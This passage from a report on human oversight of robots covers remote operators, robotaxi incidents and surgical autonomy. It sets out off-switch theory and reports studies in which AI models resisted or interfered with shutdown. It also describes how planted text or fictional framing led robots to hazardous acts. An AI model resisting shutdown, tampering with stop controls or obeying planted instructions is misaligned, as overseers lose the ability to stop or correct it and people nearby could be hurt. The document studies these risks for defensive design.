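This would work if the robots called in strict rotation. Robots that get stuck at random don't. During any one 30-second call, each of the other 20 robots has about a 5% chance of calling, so the operator should expect one more call on average. The chance of at least one, if the calls are independent, is

1 − e^(−1) = 63%

The table extends the example with a common queueing model, in which call lengths also vary at random around 30 seconds.

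| Robots | Chance that another robot calls during a given call | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 14% | 3 s |
| 6 | 22% | 28% | 9 s |
| 11 | 39% | 51% | 23 s |
| 21 | 63% | 87% | 95 s |

With 21 robots, a robot waits an average of about a minute and a half for the operator. That delay is tolerable if the robot is parked beside a wall with a parcel, but not if it is blocking a ward door. The formula shows how many robots can keep an operator occupied, but not how many an operator can safely supervise in a hospital.

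Robots may also ask for help at the same time, because a single event can affect many of them. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire blacked out about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask staff for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed responses. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars.

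More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

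Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly one for every 43 cars. If 1,500 cars called at once and each call took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need about 11 minutes to answer them all. Cars that reached another dark traffic light would then call again. Answering calls in order might not clear the streets, since robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some cars may have to move before others can, which is hard to arrange if remote staff treat each car separately.

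An operator who divided her attention equally among 21 robots would watch each for under three seconds a minute. Many companies no longer ask anyone to watch. Waymo's agents don't monitor cars continuously, and Tesla's connect only when software assigns them a request. This is a sensible use of staff time, but human oversight then covers only the robots that detect their own trouble and misses those that make mistakes without recognizing them.

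A company that promises oversight should publish how often its robots ask for help, how long the slowest answers take, and what a robot does while it waits. All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often staff step in. Staffing figures give at most an upper limit. If Waymo's 70 agents did nothing but answer 30-second calls, they could handle 1.4 million a week, or one for every three miles the fleet drives. The true rate is presumably far lower.

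Companies can also limit the demand on remote staff when they are busy. In its reply, Zoox describes monitoring the workload in real time and, if necessary, adding staff or putting fewer robotaxis on the road. A fixed legal ratio of robots to operators is less precise, because 20 parked delivery robots need less attention than two stuck in traffic. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a revised bill from November 2026 that would let Washington DC's regulator set such ratios, limit remote operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence.

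### Delivery robots and the 99.2% figure

On 2 December 2026 Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery platform Baemin, announced that its robots in Seoul's Gangnam District were covering 99.2% of their travel distance without human intervention. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) gives the figure as a share of journeys in its headline but as a share of distance in its text. *Baemin's delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (Lim, 2026) also gives it as a share of distance. A few days later, the headline of *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) added that staff steer the robots through every crosswalk, which is not among the company's reported statements.

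The share of distance a robot drives alone can differ greatly from the share of journeys it completes alone. If a robot drove 2.5 kilometres on every delivery and needed help for 20 metres each time, it would cover 99.2% of the distance alone but complete no journeys alone. Woowa Brothers' robots drive more than 7,000 kilometres a month, and 0.8% of that is about 56 kilometres. Those may well be the hardest kilometres, since robots request help where they are stuck.

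The company also reports that it has cut remote interventions per delivery to about an eighth of their initial level since February 2025, and that one operator can now oversee more than 20 robots instead of two or three. Lee reported that operators used to watch every robot continuously, whereas the system now gives them a specific task when a robot needs help. The increase in robots per operator therefore reflects a change in how operators supervise as well as better robots.

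### Company staff inside the home

A remote operator steering a humanoid around a home sees bedrooms, medicine and children, while the operator of a robot on a pavement sees only what any passer-by could. When the Wall Street Journal tested 1X's home robot NEO in October 2025, a voice explained, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes this along with 1X's description of the service, which says that NEO works autonomously by default and that an owner can schedule a company "Expert" to guide it through a chore it doesn't know. The recordings also help to train the AI model.

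The voice in that test is a good model of disclosure, but many makers are less clear about who is in control. Token Runner checked ten promotional videos from robot companies and found that five, from three makers, did not indicate whether the robot was acting on its own. A viewer who buys a robot because of such a video may not expect a stranger to operate it remotely in her home.

Scheduling a session shows that the owner agreed to it, but not that anyone else in the home did, such as a lodger, a visiting carer or a child's friend. The household should be able to allow remote help without letting the company keep the recordings, and to close off rooms entirely. While someone is connected, the robot should show a light that nobody can switch off remotely, and it should announce the session aloud at the start for people who can't see the light. Robotaxi companies can avoid part of this problem.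 Motional gives its remote staff access to the outside cameras but not to cameras or microphones in the cabin. A home robot can't be limited in the same way because its cameras film inside the home.

Any resident should also be able to end the session at once, without a password, an app or a working internet connection. A button on the robot can do this by cutting off the operator's access locally. The robot should then safely put down or hold whatever it is carrying and stay still. If it returned to autonomous mode instead, the AI planner might keep tidying a bedroom that the resident wanted to herself. Only someone in the home should be able to restore the operator's access, under the rule that local control takes precedence over remote control.

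### What a remote operator needs

Besides the summary that comes with a takeover request, the operator needs a live view all around the robot, including the floor near its wheels, and a visible warning when the image is out of date. When the robot asks a question, the operator should be able to answer "can't tell", and the robot should then stay where it is.

Training should match the kinds of request a remote operator will handle. Motional's programme takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. Waymo tests agents separately on each kind of request and recertifies them every six months. May Mobility turns poorly handled calls into simulations for later training. Operators also need rest, and the companies' schedules differ widely. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes.

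The location of remote staff has attracted more political attention than their training. Half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers a serious risk. It is reasonable to require agents to know the traffic rules where the cars operate, but it was an agent in Michigan who gave the wrong answer about the school bus.

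For the ward robot, the operator's permissions could look like this:

| Action | Condition |
|---|---|
| Stop the robot | She has logged in |
| Answer a question or suggest a path | She has passed the test for that kind of request |
| Drive the robot | She holds control, the picture is live, the delay is below a set limit, and the robot caps its speed |
| Open a locked compartment | Someone on the ward has confirmed who is there |
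| Restart after a person pressed stop | Not from a distance |
| Change the safety limits | Not from this console |

The robot has to enforce these conditions itself, because a rule that exists only in the console's software won't stop someone who bypasses the console. It also has to verify who is sending the commands. A password alone is too weak, since people share and lose them. Tesla and Waymo require *multi-factor authentication* backed by hardware, so a thief would need a physical device as well as the login. May Mobility uses certificates at both ends of the link, so the vehicle and the company can verify each other's identity.

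Logging in should not give an operator access to every robot. Waymo limits each agent's account to the tools that agent has passed tests for, and agents cannot access the system that enforces this limit. A hospital could go further by granting access to one robot for one call and ending that access automatically when the call or the operator's shift ends. Aurora links each recorded session to the specialist's user identity, so investigators can establish who gave which advice. This matters when a court considers the operator's liability.

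The kind of remote control a robot allows also determines how much damage an intruder can do with a stolen login. An intruder can't steer Aurora's trucks remotely because they have no function for it. But someone who controls the advice channel can still answer "No" to a vehicle's query about a school bus, so remote assistance needs the same protection as remote driving.

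## Keeping the AI below the people who can stop it

Logins and certificates keep outsiders from commanding the ward robot, but the AI planner issues commands all day with the hospital's permission. It also differs from ordinary automation in ways that affect whether people can stop it.

A conveyor belt's program contains nothing about the stop button, so nothing the program does makes a stop less likely. An AI planner chooses actions by how well they serve its task. If it can predict that someone will stop it, it may choose an action that makes the stop less likely simply because that makes success more likely, even if it has no fear of being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't complete the task if it is switched off first.

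A conveyor also takes commands only from its control panel, whereas a planner that understands language may act on any sentence its cameras or microphones pick up. On a hospital ward, that includes a visitor's joke, speech from a television and a note taped to a door.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models interruption as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action but is unsure how much the person would value it. It can act at once, bypassing her; switch itself off, which has a value of 0; or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

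Suppose the action is clearing a bedside table. It is worth +10 with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, the robot throws away something the patient needs, and the action is worth −20.

act at once: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

wait for a perfect judge: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting is worth 2 more because the person blocks the action when it would be harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse when the person is rational, and is strictly better when the robot believes the action could be good or harmful. A robot that is uncertain about what people want therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, even without a rule requiring it.

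But people make mistakes. If she errs 20% of the time in either case, waiting is worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−20) = 7.2 − 0.4 = 6.8

This is less than 7, so the incentive to defer disappears. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the calculation to any belief and any rate of human error. The table varies the robot's confidence and keeps the same payoffs.

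| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Best result without waiting | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting for a judge who errs 20% of the time | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (switches itself off) | 5 | 2 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 (acts) | 9 | 6.8 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 (acts) | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2% |

The more confident the robot is, the less human error it takes to remove its reason to wait. Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose its actions badly.

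Missing a harmful action and stopping a harmless one also have different effects. At 90% confidence, a person who let every harmful action through would leave waiting worth 7, the same as acting. Only needless stops can make waiting worth less than acting. This is awkward for a hospital that tells staff to press the button when they suspect even a one-in-a-thousand chance of injury, since nearly all of those stops will be unnecessary. If the planner gave injuries too little weight, it would count these stops as mistakes and have a reason to avoid the button.

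*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions that together guarantee that an agent of this kind shuts down when it should. Two of them are that people never request an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed. I doubt any ward could meet either condition.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

An AI may avoid being switched off even when the person overseeing it is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that helps a user delete files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the deletion code suits. The four combinations are equally likely.

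| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, her best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, for an average value of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the AI runs old-system code without asking and waits only when it has new-system code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Bypassing her for old-system code is therefore the better strategy, even though they share a goal and neither makes a mistake.

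A ward robot often has information that its operator lacks, such as the weight of the object in its gripper. In this model, the AI loses nothing by always deferring if the person has all the information the AI has. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information made the AI defer less. A better display is still useful, but a hospital can't rely on it to make the AI accept a stop.

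### Is disobedience a feature or a bug?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that disobedience is sometimes justified. They proved that a robot with a correct model of human preferences, refined by observing orders, does at least as well as one that follows every order. It does better when the person sometimes errs, because a robot that always obeys can do no better than the person's decisions.

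That advantage depends on the robot's model of what people care about. If the model leaves something out, the robot obeys too little. Suppose a planner's model of the nurses covers speed and breakages but not noise. When a nurse orders the slow, quiet route at night, nothing in the model explains her choice, so the planner treats it as a mistake. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model makes the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

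Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a robot can ignore a shutdown order when the error is in its goal. In his example, there is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, and the faulty robot counts a loss of 50 as a gain of 54. Half of the faulty robots face a situation where this matters, and they ignore the order to shut down. These cases reduce the expected value by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which is more than the robot can gain in all the others, so nobody should switch it on. If the robot must obey the shutdown order whatever its goal, the person can follow a policy worth +0.9.

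Even this fix fails if the robot can avoid the place where the button works. Carey also examined rewarding the robot for shutting down, with a reward equal to the one it would otherwise have expected. This worked when avoiding the button left the robot slightly worse off, but failed when avoiding it left the robot slightly better off. He argued that safety should depend on one small, verified module working correctly, because people need an off switch most when the rest of the system is wrong.

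*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summed up the dispute as whether such disobedience is a feature or a bug. The answer can depend on the command. Inferring what a nurse meant is useful when she asks for the wrong dressing, and a robot may have good reason to refuse an order to act. But a needless stop wastes a few minutes, so the planner gains almost nothing by second-guessing an order to stop.

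### Learning from interruptions

A robot that keeps learning after installation may learn to avoid the people who interrupt it. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 for reaching a bed by the route past the nurses' desk, and 8 for reaching it by a longer route. Nurses at the desk send it back on half of its trips past them, and it gets no reward for those trips.

Sarsa, a common learning method, values a route by what the robot actually did next, including what people made it do. It values the desk route at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot learns to take the longer route, where nobody stops it. Another method, Q-learning, values a route by the best thing the robot could have done next, so the desk route's value stays at 10 and the robot continues to pass the desk.

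In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called the second kind of learner *safely interruptible*. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that, under their definition, an interrupted agent still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Q-learning qualifies, while Sarsa and policy-gradient methods do not, though a simple modification can sometimes fix them. This matters because developers often use policy-gradient methods to train large AI models.

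A robot that ignores interruptions when it learns can miss useful lessons. If the nurses were sending the robot back because patients with walking frames gather at the desk, a safely interruptible robot would learn nothing from them. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot must treat a stop as evidence about what people want. A hospital can get some of the benefits of both approaches by leaving stops out of automatic training and having someone review the reasons for them, then add the useful lessons. Even then, a planner that can read may predict and avoid a kind of stop that it never encountered in training.

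### Why a slight preference is enough

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked whether an agent can pursue goals competently and still leave its shutdown button alone. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out one of Thornley's theorems, in which the agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what follows.

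The theorem rests on six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- Swapping equally good parts of a gamble makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button as such, only about the results.

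Suppose the agent values carrying on at 10 and being shut down at 9.9, and tampering with the shutdown button cuts the chance that someone presses it from 20% to 5%. Leaving the button alone is then worth 9.98 to the agent, and tampering is worth 9.995. The difference is tiny, but tampering carries no penalty, so the agent tampers.

Thorstad objects that a shutdown request changes the situation, because the agent learns from it that someone expects harm. An agent that cares about human wishes then won't be indifferent between honouring the request and evading it. He compares this with a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told. He is mainly arguing against the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because people couldn't shut it down, and he is right that the theorem alone doesn't establish that. A hospital has the smaller worry that one robot arm won't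 halt, and it can't inspect a purchased planner to confirm that the planner cares about the nurses' wishes.

One proposed remedy is to train agents to have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. Thorstad describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which such agents collected coins in small simulated grids. The agents did nearly as well as possible in whatever time they ran, but they chose between shorter and longer runs at random, even when a longer run would have brought more coins. A delivery robot trained this way might not recharge before a long round.

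*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements in its title. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. If a robot's AI ranked obeying a stop above making deliveries in this way, no number of deliveries could justify blocking a stop.

### What current models do

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a demonstration in which an AI model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Because there were only ten physical trials, their result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

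A competing explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous. A model that receives a shutdown signal in the middle of a task can't both finish the task and allow the shutdown, and nobody may have told it which comes first. Thorstad reports that a Google DeepMind team re-examined an earlier, text-only shutdown experiment with three leading models, and that the resistance vanished when the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen.

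Ambiguous instructions probably don't explain all shutdown resistance. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. In the robot dog simulation, explicit permission to shut down also reduced the behaviour without ending it. Clearer instructions are easy to write and worth writing, but a patient with a robot arm pressing on her leg can't be expected to phrase her objection carefully.

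Newer models mostly comply with shutdown requests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted such requests into records of coding work and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. When the models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator, they failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the set of tasks. The table shows one set, along with two tests that had no signature check. In the last column, the request was planted in a file or query result that the model read while working, so the right response was to keep working.

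| Model | Didn't comply with a real request, check available | Didn't comply with a real request, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
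| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

When models had no way to check the source of a stop request, those that were hard to fool also tended to ignore their real operator. The signature check helped most models a great deal, but it didn't guarantee that they would stop. In one set of tasks, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

Without the check, 77% of the failures were silent, and the model carried on working. A hospital that watched only for refusals would miss them. These were coding tasks, so the percentages don't carry over to robots, but controlling a robot arm wouldn't make a planner better at recognising its operator.

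### The planner proposes, and a separate layer authorises

None of the theories above identifies a property that a hospital can verify in a planner it has bought. Carey's small module is easier to verify, and it suggests a design where the planner only proposes actions and a separate, simpler layer decides whether the robot may carry them out.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that proposals follow a fixed structure, so that the deciding layer doesn't have to interpret free text. For the ward robot, a proposal could look like this, with illustrative values:

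| Part of the proposal | Example | What the separate layer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Task and source | Dressing kit to bed 12, request 4471 | That request 4471 exists and came from someone allowed to make it |
| Movement | Extend arm over the table at 0.2 m/s | Speed, force and area limits for this task |
| Conditions | No person within 30 cm of the arm | The safety sensors, not the planner's description |
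| Time limit | 20 seconds | That permission ends when the time is up |
| Exit | Draw arm back over the base | That an approved exit exists for this phase |

The layer can allow the action, restrict it (for example by lowering the speed), refuse it or refer it to a person. It should ignore any explanation the planner attaches. If the layer were a second language model that read those explanations, a persuasive explanation might get a dangerous action approved.

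The same checks must cover every channel through which the planner can affect the outside world. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a refusal in text achieves nothing if the model can still start the forbidden action through another channel. On the ward, those channels include lift calls, automatic doors and messages to other robots.

The planner must also be unable to reach the stop mechanisms. It should have no permission to change the safety controller's settings, the authorising layer's software, its own access rights or the logs. Because a robot, unlike a software agent, can physically reach things, the designer should mount the stop and reset buttons where the arm can't cover or press them, and check whether it can reach the charging cable or network socket. The stop runs through separate hardware, so the planner can't keep the motors powered even if it doesn't follow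 a stop order.

This arrangement doesn't improve the planner's goals. A planner could still propose a series of permitted actions that together cause harm, such as parking the robot in front of the nurses' desk on every trip so that nobody can reach the button. Someone has to review the pattern of proposals as well as each individual proposal.

### Who may give the planner instructions

Barez (2026) reports in *AI robots can go rogue* that he and his colleagues used text alone to get AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things. The robots rejected openly malicious commands but accepted harmful ones presented as fiction. He calls for safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right.

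A planner receives its orders, its rules and everything else it reads as one stream of data, so the designer has to give each source a rank outside that stream. Labelling some text as more important isn't enough. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

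| Source | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Stop button and safety controller | Stop or limit the robot without the planner, which is only notified |
| Hospital's standing rules, digitally signed | Set which tasks and areas are permitted |
| Logged-in nurse, remote operator or fleet system | Give the robot tasks, in the order set by the priority table |
| Patient's speech | Stop the robot; make any other request through a nurse |
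| Signs, labels, screens, documents and overheard speech | Provide information only |

Text and speech in the robot's surroundings carry no authority, but they can still be useful. A sign that reads "wet floor" can lead the planner to slow down, which needs no authorisation. A sign that reads "take the medicine trolley to the car park" should have no effect on what the robot does. It might fool the planner into proposing the trip, but the proposal would fail because no authorised person requested it.

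The check is weaker against a false sign that changes how the robot does a permitted task. If someone swaps the numbers on two beds, a valid request may lead the planner to propose delivering the kit to the wrong patient. The separate layer should therefore compare the robot's position with the hospital's map.

The patient's spoken stop needs a path that bypasses the planner, such as a small speech detector that triggers the stop when it recognizes one of a few fixed words. The detector won't reliably distinguish the patient from a visitor or a television, but that is acceptable because a false stop usually does little harm. The signature check that Biyani and colleagues tested is better suited to commands that start or redirect motion, and to remote stops that could halt a whole fleet.

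### Stopping more than the robot

Pressing the button on one robot doesn't necessarily stop the AI behind it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. If the planner runs in a data centre, it may respond to a halted delivery by sending another robot. Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, recommend identifying who has technical control at each level where someone could intervene. For the ward, the list might be:

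| What someone stops | Who can do it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| One robot's motion | Anyone beside it | The planner, which may reassign the task |
| One task, on every robot | Nurse in charge of the shift | The planner's other tasks |
| The planner's permission to command robots | Hospital's technical staff | The model itself, and any robot completing its approved exit |
| The model, for all customers | The company that runs it | Each robot's local safety functions |

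Perez used two language models to classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. About 80% of the 1,213 he kept involved no stop. In cases of physical harm where a stop was possible but absent, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop the AI rather than the legal authority. The proportions are approximate because language models did the classifying, but they support building the technical means before an incident occurs.

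In May 2026, researchers, companies and government bodies met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety, and they included interruptibility among ten principles for managing AI agents. The principle is that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the controls they use to do this. Developers should build these controls outside the agent's own reasoning, with options ranging from slowing the agent down to ending it completely. This matches the separation proposed here, and the ward robot's stop, slow and redirect commands already cover most of that range.

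Reversal is the hardest part of the principle to apply to a robot, because many physical actions can't be undone. The principle makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for undoing what the agent does, so on a hospital ward, the nurses would have to repair what the robot had done. The authorising layer should require a person's approval before the robot begins any action that nobody can reverse.

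## Control of robots in surgery and care

Requiring a person to approve every irreversible action suits a hospital ward, where such actions are rare. But nearly every cut in an operating theatre is irreversible, and a surgeon can't approve each one separately. Nurses in intensive care have little attention to spare for a robot. Someone who eats with the help of a feeding arm may be unable to press its stop button.

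### Levels of surgical autonomy

Surgical robots have their own scale of autonomy, which *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* credits to Yang and colleagues, and no surgical robot has reached the scale's top level.

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The robot copies the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon controls the instruments, and the robot steadies or constrains them |
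| 2 | Task autonomy | The robot carries out a subtask that the surgeon chose, under supervision |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot performs whole tasks while the surgeon watches and can intervene |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot performs a procedure with very little intervention |
| 5 | Full autonomy | No surgeon takes part |

Most robots in hospitals are near the bottom of the autonomy scale. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, 86% of the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared are at level 1 and 6% are at level 3. The da Vinci system, in which a surgeon controls every movement from a console, counts as level 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0. Part of the difference is that the thoracic review uses a version of the scale that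 starts at 1.

*Surgery 4.0* assigns a much higher level, level 4, to laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the laser to the eye, and the laser then cuts in a programmed sequence. Robots that mill bone for implants work similarly. These machines follow a plan that a surgeon approved before they started. A learned model at level 2 may instead choose the path of every movement as it goes, so it can be harder to supervise than a level 4 laser.

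### Learned models at the operating table

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, tested a learned model on the 17-step clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal. The model completed the stage without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders tested. The gallbladders were outside the animal, and the model had not encountered them in training.

*SRT-H* describes a system with two layers. The upper layer processes camera images and issues an instruction in ordinary language, and the lower layer turns that instruction into movement. If the upper layer detects a mistake, it replaces the task instruction with a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The training data consisted of about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. In some demonstrations, the demonstrator deliberately began with an error, such as a missed grasp, and then recovered from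 it.

The system corrected itself an average of six times per procedure, ZME Science reported. Even a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish only 84% of 17-step procedures without an error (0.99^17), so the ability to recover is very important. In one recorded case, the clip applier was about to close on two tubes when the upper layer redirected it to one. Nothing else in the system would have caught the mistake if that layer had missed it, so when the robot operates on a patient, a surgeon should confirm the target before the clip closes.

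With eight successes in eight attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The organs also didn't move with breathing or bleed, though the model still worked when the team added red dye to imitate blood. The robot also responded to voice commands, according to The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025). Voice commands are a good way for a surgeon to redirect a robot, but they are too slow to be the only way to stop it.

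In a newer trial, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*) trained a model on 849 recordings of a surgeon removing the appendix from rabbits with hand-held instruments. Two robot arms then attempted the operation on four other live rabbits. The surgeon pressed a key to tell the model which phase to carry out (approach, lift, approach for the cut, or cut) and could take back control at any moment.

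The team had built a second model to recognise the phase from video. It agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of the steps that the first model controlled, so the surgeon continued to identify the phase herself. In earlier simulations, relying on a predicted phase had cut the success rate for lifts from 81% to 31%.

The model also controlled the electric current that cuts and seals tissue, subject to five conditions. Its request had to be strong enough and come twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed, the system had to be armed, and an operator's interlock had to permit the current. The last two let people withhold the current without having to judge the model's movements.

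The robot finished the operation in three of the four rabbits, taking between 15 and 34 seconds under the model's control. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position, and a separate program that monitors the joint limits stopped it before the model could act. The surgeon finished that operation by hand, and all four animals were alive a week later. The check before each handover was less convincing, because in two of the three successes the surgeon handed over even though two of the six starting measurements were outside the range in the recordings. A hospital should decide beforehand which readings rule out a handover.

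Narrower automation has reached patients. Wu and colleagues list a first trial of automatic robotic repair of the aorta, the body's main artery, which succeeded in all four patients without major complications. The surgeon supervised from a console and had set in advance the threshold for taking over.

A robot's appearance is a poor guide to its autonomy. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports that two humanoid robots removed gallbladders from live pigs in July 2026. One handled the instruments while the other held the camera and pulled tissue aside. Surgeons were operating both robots, Cockerill (2026) reported in *World First*.

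### Why freezing can be the wrong stop

A factory arm is usually harmless once it is still. Inside a patient, the tissue keeps moving after the instrument has stopped. Suppose breathing shifts an organ by 1 centimetre against a gripper that holds it, and the tissue resists stretching with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre. If the brakes lock the arm rigidly, the pull on the tissue reaches

300 × 0.01 = 3 newtons

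If the arm instead yields like a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the two stretch together and the combined stiffness falls to 300 × 100 / (300 + 100) = 75 newtons per metre. The pull is then only 0.75 newtons. These figures are illustrative. An emergency stop that cuts the power and clamps the brakes can tear what the robot is holding because it stops the arm from yielding.

A controlled withdrawal avoids this. The current is switched off, the jaws open, and the instrument moves slowly back along the line of its shaft while someone watches through the camera. But withdrawal can also kill the patient if the jaws were holding a torn blood vessel shut.

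| What the instrument is doing | Danger if it freezes | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Moving in open space | Tissue may drift into it | Hold, then withdraw under camera view |
| Gripping bowel or another soft organ | Breathing or a cough may tear it | Yield to movement until a surgeon opens the jaws |
| Holding a bleeding vessel shut | The vessel may tear further | Keep the grip, yielding to movement, until a surgeon has another way to stop the bleeding |
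| Cutting with electric current | The tip goes on burning | Current off at once, then hold |
| Pushing a needle through tissue | The needle may cut sideways | Yield to movement until a surgeon frees the needle |

The robot can't reliably distinguish a vessel from a fold of bowel, so it shouldn't choose between the rows by itself. It can cut the current and keep a soft grip without identifying what is in its jaws, but opening them should require a person who can see what they are holding.

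### Three people around one patient

In current robotic surgery, the robot follows the surgeon's commands and the surgeon can override it in real time, as *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes. But the surgeon sits at a console away from the patient and lacks information that two other people have.

| Person | Commands | Way to stop the robot | Notices first |
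|---|---|---|---|
| Console surgeon | The instruments and camera | Releases the controls | What the instruments are touching |
| Bedside assistant | Instrument changes, detaching the arms | Presses the button on the robot | An arm pressing on the patient |
| Anaesthetist | Breathing, drugs | Calls a halt, and should have a button too | Falling blood pressure, or muscles starting to move again |

Each member of the surgical team should be able to stop the robot, but should not assume that stopping it solves a colleague's problem. If the patient's heart stops, the anaesthetist needs the robot arms off the chest, and a robot that has halted in place is still in the way. If the gas that holds the abdomen open makes blood pressure fall, the anaesthetist may want to release the gas, but the abdomen would then sink onto the instruments and the surgeon would lose her view. The team has to withdraw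 or secure the instruments first, so they should rehearse the sequence and know how long it takes.

Separating the surgeon from the bedside team can also weaken communication and situational awareness, according to *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* (Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante, 2026). A call to stop should therefore get a spoken reply. Where software performs part of the operation, *The robotic PIANO* recommends that each automated function have a declared handover plan, known failure modes, override rights and an accountable supervisor. The theatre team could read these out before the first cut.

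### When the surgeon is in another city

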